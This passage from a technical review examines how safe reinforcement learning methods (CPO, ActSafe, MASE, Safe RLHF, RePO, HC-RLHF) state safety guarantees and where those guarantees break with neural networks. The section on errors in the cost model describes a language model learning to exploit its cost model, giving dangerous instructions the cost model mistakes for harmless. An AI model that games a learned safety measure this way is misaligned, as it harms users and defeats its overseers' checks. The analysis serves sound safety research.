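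The program adds λ times the networks' disagreement to the predicted cost instead of calculating the worst case directly. The sum would be pessimistic for a large enough λ, but As and colleagues treat λ as an ordinary tuning parameter.

As and colleagues also drop the safe starting policies, because they consider it impractical to keep a randomly initialized network safe without prior knowledge. Instead, they let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps, or 200 episodes of 1,000 steps, without penalizing unsafe behavior. The guarantee doesn't cover these episodes. This may be acceptable under supervision or in a simulator, but if 200 dangerous episodes are too risky for a robot, it would need another source of data.

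The experiments support pessimism as a design principle. With a Gaussian process on a pendulum task, ActSafe incurred no cost over ten episodes of exploration, whereas a version that used only the average prediction violated the constraint. On three image-based Safety Gym tasks, the neural version had far fewer violations after the warm-up than CPO and two model-based methods, though it earned slightly less reward than one of the model-based methods. Replacing its optimizer, LB-SGD, with an augmented Lagrangian method led to violations during training. LB-SGD requires unbiased estimates, a condition that As and colleagues acknowledge they can't formally satisfy.

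CERL, an earlier method, also combines an ensemble with LB-SGD. In *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, As, Krause and Sukhija (2024) assume that the true dynamics are among the plausible models, and concede that this is hard to verify. They call it "practically impossible" to guarantee safe exploration theoretically in general, because LB-SGD's assumptions are so hard to meet.

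In tests on three Safety Gym tasks, only CERL stayed within the cost limit throughout training, while another model-based method and CPO took about 1.5 million steps to get within it. But each cost measurement, taken after a round of training, was an average over ten episodes. If episode costs had a standard deviation of 20, such an average would have a standard error of 6.3. The plots also show the median of five training runs, which can be below the limit while two of the runs are above it.

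### MASE: error bars and an emergency stop

A guarantee can also cover each action instead of the expected cost. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) proposes MASE, which estimates the immediate cost of an action as μ, with an error of at most Γ. The agent may take the action only if μ + Γ is within the current limit. If no action meets this condition, the agent makes an emergency stop, receives a penalty so that it learns to avoid the situation, and starts a new episode.

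If the error bars are valid for all states and actions, every action meets its safety limit, whatever network chose it. The hard parts are the error bars and the stop. Wachi and colleagues prove safety and near-optimality for generalized linear models, in which the cost depends on a weighted sum of features. Their practical version uses a Gaussian process for safety and a deep network for reward, and it had no safety violations on Safety Gym, even during training.

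The stop must always return the agent to the starting state. A person can pick up a small robot and put it back, but a car on a motorway can't stop at once, and nobody can carry a Mars rover back to its starting point. Wachi and colleagues suggest learning a return policy as future work, but that policy would need its own safety argument.

### What the guarantees cost, and recent results

The methods differ mainly in where estimation enters the proof:

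| Method | Main assumptions | Sample cost | What breaks with deep networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence test | Independent episodes, bounded costs, one fixed policy | 1,000 episodes for a margin of 3.9 on costs up to 100 | Nothing, but it doesn't cover training |
| LB-SGD for CMDPs | Safe start, known smoothness, accurate cost estimates | Grows as 1/ε⁶, with a factor of 10⁴⁴ at γ = 0.99 | The smoothness bound; accuracy, if a critic supplies the costs |
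| C-TRPO | Exact costs, infinitely small updates | No finite-sample bound | The trust region can contain unsafe policies |
| C3PO | Exact advantages, large enough penalty | No finite-sample bound | The penalty acts on estimated costs |
| ActSafe | Safe start, known cost, smooth dynamics, calibrated model | Safe from the first episode; near-optimal after at least the order of T⁶/ε² | Calibration; the safe start |
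| CERL | True dynamics among the plausible models | No finite-sample bound | An ensemble may miss the true dynamics |
| MASE | Valid error bars, reliable emergency stop | Safe from the first episode | Error bars, if a network supplies them |

Recent theorems with explicit sample bounds mostly concern simpler problems. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds the total constraint violation over K episodes. The part of the bound due to limited data grows as √(SAH³K), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the length of an episode. For a grid of 3,600 cells with four actions and 200 steps per episode, reducing this part to an average of 1 per episode would take about 10¹¹ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a robot with continuous states, S is infinite, and so is the bound. Episodes below the limit can also offset those above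 it in the total.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) avoids both problems in linear CMDPs, where transitions, rewards and costs are linear in known features. Its algorithm has zero violation in every episode and falls back on a given safe policy only a logarithmic number of times. This is a much better guarantee for exploration, but the algorithm needs the features to compute its first confidence bound, and a deep network learns its features during training.

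The 2026 theorem by Mestres and colleagues comes closer to deep reinforcement learning because it allows general differentiable policies. However, it is impractical to apply because it requires too many samples and the bias of learned critics is unknown.

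## Constrained training of language models with learned cost models

The largest networks in constrained reinforcement learning are language models. Achiam and colleagues' humanoid had a policy network of about 9,000 parameters, whereas even a small language model can have billions. Language models also lack an exact cost, because no program can reliably count harmful answers the way a simulator can count a robot's steps in a forbidden zone. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a cost model, to score how harmful an answer is. Unlike a safety critic, which predicts a cost that the simulator later measures, a cost model defines the cost, so its mistakes become part of the constraint.

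### Safe RLHF

A language model is a policy that receives a prompt x and chooses a response y. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train it on people's preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A single comparison mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, which often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) had annotators compare responses separately on each, and trained a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harmfulness.

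The cost model assumes that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y is more harmful than y′) = σ(C(x, y) − C(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Comparisons determine only the differences between costs, so annotators also label a response as harmful if it poses a risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violations. Training treats σ(C) as the probability of that label, which makes a cost of zero the boundary between harmless and harmful.

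Dai and colleagues' stated goal is C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every response the model might give. They consider this too difficult for reinforcement learning and constrain the average instead:

E[C(x, y)] ≤ d,

where the average covers prompts as well as responses. The cost limit d was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. PPO maximizes reward minus λ times cost, with a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

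The multiplier follows an unusual rule in which ln λ changes by αλ(J_C − d) at each update, where α is a step size and J_C is a moving average of the cost model's recent scores. A small λ therefore grows slowly. With α = 0.04, as in the later rounds, and an average cost 1 above the limit, λ takes about 225 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1, whereas the ordinary primal-dual update would take 23 with the same step size. The penalty could therefore be slow to return after a long period within the limit.

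Dai and colleagues applied Safe RLHF to Alpaca-7B, an early chat model. Annotators labeled 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful. After three rounds of training, they labeled 2.45% as harmful and also preferred the new answers for helpfulness. In GPT-4's evaluations, training with a fixed penalty gave worse trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness at all seven weights tried, from 0.01 to 100. The human labels are good evidence that training reduced actual harm on prompts of this kind, but no theorem guarantees that Safe RLHF will do so.

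### Errors in the cost model

Safe RLHF adds three approximations to those of an ordinary primal-dual method: a trained model estimates the cost, optimization can exploit that model's errors, and the constraint limits the average cost across prompts.

On test data, the cost models from the three rounds correctly classified 95.6%, 84.5% and 85.9% of responses as harmful or harmless. An error rate of one in seven may be low enough to guide training, but it is too high to measure rare harm. If the last model misclassified harmful and harmless responses at the same rate, it would flag about 16% of responses when only 2.45% were harmful, and most of the flags would be false alarms. The human labels are uncertain too, since annotators agreed on safety only 66.5% of the time.

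Test accuracy also doesn't tell us how the cost model will perform after training has changed the responses. For a fixed λ, the exact solution to a KL-penalized problem is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y))/β),

where π_ref is the starting model and β is the weight on KL divergence. Suppose a prompt asks for dangerous instructions. The starting model refuses 999 times in 1,000, and otherwise gives the instructions in a form that the cost model mistakes for harmless. If both responses have the same cost and the instructions have a reward higher by 1, then at β = 0.1 the exact solution gives the instructions 96% of the time. A cost model that was wrong about one response in 1,000 before training would then be wrong about nearly all of them.

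Training normally stops well before this optimum, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* describes how the scores from a learned reward model can still keep rising while the responses get worse. Dai and colleagues reduce the risk by retraining the reward and cost models in each round on responses from the latest language model, and by adding prompts that researchers wrote to provoke harmful answers. This corrects errors exposed in earlier rounds, but not those the language model learned to exploit in the last round, so the final human labels are very important.

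### Harm that an average hides

Even a perfect cost model wouldn't make the average constraint safe for every user. Suppose 5 prompts in every 100 ask about drugs, and the language model always answers them with dangerous advice that has a cost of 15. The other 95 prompts get harmless answers with a cost of −4. The average is

(95 × (−4) + 5 × 15)/100 = −3.05,

which is within the limit of −3. Everyone who asks about drugs gets dangerous advice, and the multiplier falls because the constraint appears to have room to spare.

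Learned costs can be negative, so very harmless answers can offset harmful ones. This can't happen in the robot tasks when the limit is zero, because their costs are never negative. If the cost of the harmless answers fell from −4 to −8, the language model could give dangerous advice on 21 prompts in 100 and still meet the limit, though that drop would lower the predicted probability that a harmless answer is harmful only from 1.8% to 0.03%.

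Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this effect "safety compensation". They began one experiment with a language model whose average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe according to the cost model. Further training with the average constraint didn't make it safer.

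### Penalizing each violation

Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, replaces the cost C with max(0, C). A harmless response then contributes zero, however harmless it is. In the drug example, the average cost becomes 0.05 × 15 = 0.75, which violates a limit of zero. During training, every response affects the reward objective, and those with a positive cost also incur a penalty. The weight on this penalty rises, up to a ceiling, whenever a batch contains a violation, and it never falls.

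In Theorem 1, Peng and colleagues state that the penalized problem is equivalent to requiring C ≤ 0 for every response if the penalty weight has no ceiling. The theorem doesn't bound the number of violations after training. The program also caps this weight and estimates its gradients from batches. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to find a model that meets the requirement. A language model normally gives every possible response some probability, so it can't exclude harmful ones completely unless the program discards unlikely words.

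They trained Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, and used Dai and colleagues' published model as the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca:

| Model and training | Average learned cost | Unsafe according to the cost model | Unsafe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
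| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

The Alpaca results fit the explanation well. Safe RLHF and RePO have similar average costs, but RePO has less than half as many unsafe responses according to the cost model. But the two Alpaca models came from different research groups and may differ in other ways. Peng and colleagues trained both Llama versions themselves, but RePO's average cost on Llama is also much lower, so its lower harm rate could reflect a stronger penalty overall.

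After RePO, GPT-4 classified more than a quarter of responses as unsafe, while the cost model classified 3.9% as unsafe. The two evaluations used mostly different prompts, so the gap can't be attributed to errors in the cost model alone. But the 3.9% figure is less trustworthy because RePO had trained against the same cost model.

### High-confidence RLHF

HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keeps the constraint on average cost but adds a confidence test like those used before releasing a policy. It first trains a candidate model under a stricter constraint, which adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average. It then tests the candidate's average learned cost on 4,000 held-out prompts and returns no model if the candidate fails.

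According to Theorem 4.2, the probability of returning a model whose average learned cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, which was 10% in the experiments. The theorem assumes that the sample average is normally distributed and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. As printed, the test compares the cost with zero whatever limit the designer has chosen, so the proof covers only a limit of zero. Subtracting the chosen limit from the cost before the comparison would fix this.

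The test accounts for sampling error, which is probably the smallest error here. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, the margin for 4,000 prompts is about 0.2. A cost model that underestimated harm by an average of 1 would add an error five times as large, and the test couldn't detect it.

It is also unclear what a cost of zero means in HC-RLHF. Its cost model is trained only on comparisons, without the harm labels that Safe RLHF uses. Adding 5 to the cost of every response to a prompt leaves those comparisons unchanged but can change whether the language model passes the safety test. Regularization may keep the scores near zero, but it doesn't make zero the boundary between harmless and harmful responses.

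The experiments used Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. In 30 trials with the smallest model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit on a large set of held-out prompts. If the trials were independent, the failure rate is below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the promised 10%. But every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject a bad one. In single trials with Llama3.2-3B, HC-RLHF met all five limits from 0 to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

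All these failures were measured with the cost model. A separate judge, GPT-4o mini, compared the two methods' Llama models on 100 prompts and rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29. This is borderline evidence of an improvement, and the comparison does not measure how often either model's answers are harmful.

The assumption about prompts is a serious restriction for a public chatbot. In the earlier example, if drug questions rose from 5% to 30% of prompts, the average cost would rise from −3.05 to 1.7 even if the model didn't change. The paper acknowledges that attackers may rephrase their requests and that such shifts can weaken the guarantee.

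### Convergence theory and newer constraints

Constrained alignment is easier to analyze than robot control in one respect. When each episode has one prompt and one response, the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Average reward and cost are therefore linear in the response probabilities, and the KL penalty is convex. By ordinary convex optimization, the duality gap is zero if all policies are allowed and at least one is strictly feasible. A real language model, like a robot's network, can't represent every policy, so a gap may remain that depends on which policies it can represent.

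*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) bounds the lost reward and the constraint violation for a method based on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reinforcement learning stage. It leaves parametrized policies for future work because they can make the problem non-convex. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses optimistic updates to address the oscillation of primal-dual methods, as Moskovitz and colleagues did. Both papers assume Bradley–Terry preferences, and their guarantees apply to scores inferred from those preferences, so even a violation bound of zero wouldn't rule out harmful answers.

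Experiments in this line of work can use very small language models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its algorithm on Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters, and measures harm with a cost model from Dai and colleagues that is about 100 times larger.

*Safety as a Budget* (2026), which trains models that answer questions about images, changes the constraint to limit the average probability of harmful help on harmful prompts and of refusal on benign ones. Probabilities can't be negative, so very harmless answers can't offset harmful ones. With a budget of 2%, fewer than 4% of responses to harmful prompts could have a probability of harm above one half, though those responses could all concern the same subject. A model again estimates these probabilities. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which also handles images, keeps Safe RLHF's average constraint and its moving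 average of learned costs.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the mean. The paper's own method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies constraints to individual samples in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers. This removes averaging over those samples, but the model's behavior on new prompts still depends on how the network generalizes.

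To get a guarantee about actual harm, a designer could apply the confidence test to human labels instead of learned costs. If annotators labeled 2.45% of 1,000 independent responses as harmful, Hoeffding's inequality would put the true rate of such labels below 6.4% with 95% confidence. The bound would apply only to one finished model on similar prompts, and how well it reflected actual harm would depend on the annotators' judgment.

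*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concerns safety during training instead. Zeroth-order methods estimate gradients by comparing measurements at nearby parameter values, and they generally need more measurements as the number of parameters grows. If people had to supply those measurements for a large language model, paying them could become the main expense.

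## Levels of safety assurance and the use of the word "safe"

Researchers call a language model "safe" when its average learned cost is low enough, but a robot controller "safe" when it can never leave a verified set of states. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a survey of control theory and reinforcement learning, sorts these different kinds of assurance into three levels.

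### Three levels of assurance

In the survey's notation, each constraint has a function c that is zero or negative whenever the robot satisfies the constraint. The levels, from strongest to weakest, are:

- Level III: c ≤ 0 at every time step.
- Level II: at every time step, c ≤ 0 with probability at least p, where p is between 0 and 1.
- Level I: the method encourages c ≤ 0. It may allow violations and penalize them, or it may limit only the expected total, J_C ≤ d.

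The CMDP constraint limits the expected total, so even the exact linear program for a CMDP, which uses no estimates, reaches only the lowest level of safety assurance.

A lower level can give a stricter guarantee than a higher one, because Level II applies p to each step separately. With p = 0.99, a robot may spend 10 of every 1,000 steps in the forbidden zone. If violations at different steps were independent, only about one 1,000-step episode in 23,000 would have none. A Level I limit of 0.01 expected violations per episode is much stricter, because at least 99% of episodes then have no violation. Every step therefore also meets Level II with p = 0.99.

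Brunke and colleagues describe an earlier taxonomy, covering work up to 2015, that sorts methods by whether they change how the agent explores or what it optimizes, rather than by the strength of their guarantees. Wachi and colleagues' survey sorts methods by the period in which safety holds. A full description of a guarantee includes both this period and the level of safety.

### Each method placed twice

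Level I covers both a proven limit on expected cost and a penalty with no proof behind it. Most constrained methods therefore stay at Level I when networks replace their exact quantities, even though they lose their bound. In this table, "encouraged" means Level I without a bound:

| Method | What the theory gives | What the neural-network version gives |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | Level I: expected cost at most the limit plus a slack | Encouraged |
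| Lyapunov, finite states | Level I: expected cost within the limit | Encouraged |
| Lyapunov, a-projection | Level I, if the values are exact | Encouraged |
| CSC | Level II, if the critic's overestimate cancels the slack | Encouraged |
| Recovery RL | No theorem | Encouraged |
| Primal-dual | Level I, for the average of the training policies | Encouraged, for the last policy |
| Exact penalty (P3O) | Level I, at the optimum | Encouraged |
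| ActSafe | Level I, for every policy, with confidence 1 − δ | Encouraged |
| MASE | Level II, if the error bars are valid | Level II with a calibrated safety model, otherwise encouraged |
| Hamilton–Jacobi filter | Level III, with known dynamics and exact values | Encouraged, unless tests establish a failure rate |
| High-confidence test | Level I, for one fixed policy, with stated confidence | The same |

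CSC's theory could reach Level II because its cost return is a probability of failure. If at most 3% of episodes end in failure, the chance of failure at any step is also at most 3%. Brunke and colleagues nevertheless write that methods that filter actions with a learned, model-free critic "can only grant" Level I. This seems right for CSC as implemented, since the filter is only as reliable as its critic.

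The confidence level in ActSafe's theorem doesn't qualify the theorem for Level II. It is the probability that the learned model's error bars contain the true dynamics, whereas p in Level II is the probability that the robot satisfies its constraint at a given step. A designer could be 99% confident that a robot's expected cost is at most 25 even if the robot collides with something in every episode.

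The higher levels have the same gap between theory and program. Some robot controllers use a Gaussian process to predict how far the robot may stray from its planned path, and tighten the constraints by that distance. The prediction error stops being Gaussian as it passes through nonlinear dynamics, so designers have to approximate it. They often also hold the predicted variance fixed over the planning horizon so that the controller can run in real time. According to Brunke and colleagues, these approximations can cause the controller to violate the Level II constraint. They also warn that errors in a learned barrier function, which marks the edge of a safe set, can lead a robot to apply "falsely certified control inputs".

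### Claims, premises and caveats

The researchers behind CPO, the Lyapunov methods, CSC and Recovery RL all printed caveats, but not in their abstracts:

| Work | Claim in the abstract | Premise | Authors' own caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achiam and colleagues, CPO | "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration" | Each update solves the trust-region problem exactly, with true costs | Approximation errors may "produce an infeasible iterate" |
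| Chow and colleagues, 2018 | A way to "guarantee the global safety of a behavior policy during training" | A feasible first policy, known dynamics and an exact solution in every state | The deep version keeps these properties if its approximations "have low errors" |
| Chow and colleagues, 2020 | "enforcing near-constraint satisfaction for every policy update" | The Lyapunov condition holds in every state, with exact values | Safety holds "in the absence of function approximation error" |
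| Bharadhwaj and colleagues, CSC | "provably upper bound the likelihood of catastrophic failures at every training iteration" | An exact update, and a critic that overestimates risk by enough | The critic has early errors "which we cannot account for precisely" |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, Recovery RL | A trade-off between violations and successes that is 2 to 20 times more efficient in simulation | No theorem, but an argument that assumes the critic "is correct" | Formal guarantees are future work |

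The first four abstracts don't mention that errors in learned values can break the bounds. The caveats appear later, in CPO's implementation section, in one clause about SDPI, in a parenthesis in the 2020 introduction, and in CSC's closing discussion. Recovery RL's abstract makes the most modest claim of the five, reporting a measured comparison rather than promising a bound.

The body of the CSC paper is also more cautious than its abstract. Bharadhwaj and colleagues write that, because they assume nothing about the structure of the environment, they "cannot guarantee" that the agent avoids unsafe states and can at best reduce the probability of failure in each episode. In the discussion, however, they say they "provably demonstrated" that this probability is bounded throughout training, and then describe the network errors that the proof leaves out.

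Sometimes "guarantee" refers only to a measurement. In their 2018 results, Chow and colleagues write that SDPI and SDQN earned good returns "while guaranteeing safety", although Proposition 1 did not cover these agents. The learning curves show that the agents' average costs were within the limit. This is useful, but a second set of runs could have turned out differently.

### From "safe" to "near-safe"

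Chow and colleagues released their continuous-control paper as a preprint in 2019 and published it in 2020 with several claims reworded:

| Subject | 2019 preprint | 2020 publication |
|---|---|---|
| Policies the agent runs | "safe policies" | "near-safe policies" |
| Effect of each update | "guaranteeing near-constraint satisfaction" | "enforcing near-constraint satisfaction" |
| Step that corrects an infeasible policy | "ensures near-constraint satisfaction" | "further decreases the constraint cost" |
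| Results during training | A better balance of performance and "constraint satisfaction" | A better balance of performance and "near-constraint satisfaction" |

The new wording for the corrective step is the clearest improvement, because the step tries to reduce the cost but is not guaranteed to reduce it enough. The published version also adds a footnote that defines "safety" as satisfying the CMDP constraint, unlike in control theory, where it means satisfying hard constraints. This definition puts the paper at Level I in the survey's terms.

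Chow and colleagues' revision was incomplete, as they kept "safe" in the title and "safe to be deployed" in the introduction. They also don't say how near "near-safe" is, so under a limit of 25, a policy with a cost of 26 and one with a cost of 60 could both qualify. CPO at least defines "near" with a formula, although the formula allows a very large excess.

### CPO's guarantee in later papers

Achiam and colleagues describe CPO's guarantee in several ways. In the abstract they call it "near-constraint satisfaction", while in the introduction they present CPO as the first method of its kind to guarantee that every policy during learning satisfies the constraints. In the discussion they say, more accurately, that CPO "approximates the theoretically-guaranteed algorithm in a principled way". Later authors could cite the same paper for a strong or a weak version of the guarantee.

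In 2018, Chow and colleagues repeated the strong version, writing that CPO's "policy is safe during training" without mentioning the approximations. They introduced CPO in much the same way in 2020, but later in that paper they said that neither CPO nor their own algorithms have a provable safety guarantee. Bharadhwaj and colleagues were more careful in their review of earlier work, writing only that CPO aims to keep cumulative cost within a limit.

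Brunke and colleagues keep the word "near" and place CPO at Level I. They mention that CPO uses surrogates estimated from data, but not that it linearizes the constraint. They also write that its updates guarantee "monotonic policy improvement", meaning the reward return never falls, but that guarantee applies to the penalized update, which Achiam and colleagues set aside because its steps would be too small. For the trust-region updates that CPO uses instead, Proposition 1 in the CPO paper allows the return to fall by as much as the slack in Proposition 2, with ε now referring to reward advantages, even without sampling error.

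The survey's summary table lists CPO, both Lyapunov papers and CSC as satisfying trajectory constraints during learning, and Recovery RL as satisfying them only after learning. Wachi and colleagues list CPO as satisfying them neither during learning nor after it. The two surveys can disagree this much because the first relies on CPO's theorem, while the second discounts the theorem because of the approximations.

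In their FIERL paper, Zaccaria and colleagues mention both the guarantee and the approximations, but also repeat the claim about monotonic improvement. They write that the cost function in their own fault-detection system serves to enforce "the desired guarantees on control". That cost counts how often the system's output leaves a tolerance band around its target. Even an exact solution would limit only the expected count, so the output could still leave the band unless the limit were zero.

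Later descriptions overstate the safety of the Lyapunov methods even more. Kushwaha and Biron credit them with "hard safety", which would be Level III, but Chow and colleagues distinguish their own work from hard constraints in a footnote.

Recent practice is mixed. Milosevic and colleagues still promise more in their 2025 abstract for C-TRPO than the program can guarantee. In 2026, Mestres and colleagues put "Towards" in their title and disclosed the assumptions their experiments didn't meet. Tetteh and Fleming made clear which quantity is safe by choosing the title *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*.

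### Is the label justified?

One defense of the word "safe" is that it names the problem under study. Chow and colleagues define a safe policy as one that satisfies the CMDP's constraints on cumulative cost, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues define safe exploration as meeting those constraints while collecting data. Thananjeyan and colleagues call policies "ε-safe", where ε is the highest acceptable discounted probability of a violation. Technical fields often give ordinary words narrow meanings, and "safe" shouldn't mislead a specialist who reads these definitions.

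Defenders can also point to the printed caveats and to how theorems help in designing algorithms. Achiam and colleagues derived CPO's surrogate constraint and trust region from their bound, which explains why a large policy change is risky even when the bound's numerical value is useless. The experiments give this argument some support. For example, C-TRPO, which uses a trust region derived from theory, had fewer violations than CPO, although C-TRPO's proof doesn't cover the program.

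Critics can reply that readers and deployers will take "safe" as an assurance, and that the papers' descriptions of physical harm encourage this reading. Achiam and colleagues motivate CPO with an industrial robot arm that could injure people nearby, and Chow and colleagues mention robots that irrevocably damage their own hardware. Brunke and colleagues write that formal guarantees are essential for certifying systems that interact with humans. An engineer looking for a formal guarantee might reasonably expect "safe" to mean Level III, or at least Level II with a stated p.

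Few readers can check every proof, either. Brunke and colleagues note that safe reinforcement learning grew from tens of publications to over a thousand within a few years. Most people will learn about a method from an abstract or a survey, which can leave out a guarantee's premises, as the history of CPO shows. This is evidence that researchers overstate guarantees when they repeat them, but not that anyone has deployed a dangerous robot as a result.

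The defense works better for "safe" than for "guarantee", because a paper can define "safe" as "within the expected-cost limit", but the definition doesn't ensure that a policy meets that limit. In Chow and colleagues' simulated navigation task, every method ended training with an average cost above the limit, so the final policies were unsafe by the paper's own definition. Caveats don't fully solve this problem, because a claim and its premise are often pages apart and later authors tend to copy only the claim.

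### What a precise claim would state

A precise safety claim would include the quantity guaranteed, the period covered, the confidence level and the assumptions. If the guarantee is a probability, the claim would also specify whether it applies to each step or to a whole episode, because a small chance of violation at each step can add up to a large one over an episode. It would also include the bound's value at the settings used in the experiments, so that readers can tell whether the bound is vacuous.

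A safety claim also has to state what it covers. If the theorem covers an exact update but the program runs an approximate one, the authors should say so in the same sentence as the claim and list the quantities replaced by approximations. They should report experimental evidence in a separate statement, with the number of training runs and test episodes, and the worst results as well as the average.

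For CPO, such a claim could read: "If each update solves the trust-region problem exactly with true costs, the next policy's expected discounted cost exceeds the limit by at most 5,600ε, which can be more than the largest possible cost. Our program linearizes the constraint and estimates it from samples, and we have no bound for the program. On five simulated tasks, with five or ten training runs each, the average constrained cost stayed close to the limit. On four of the tasks, the constrained cost was a shaped cost that includes predicted risk."

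A designer who has tested a finished policy can make a shorter claim: "Based on 1,000 independent test episodes, we are 95% confident that this policy's expected cost on this task is at most 25 per episode."
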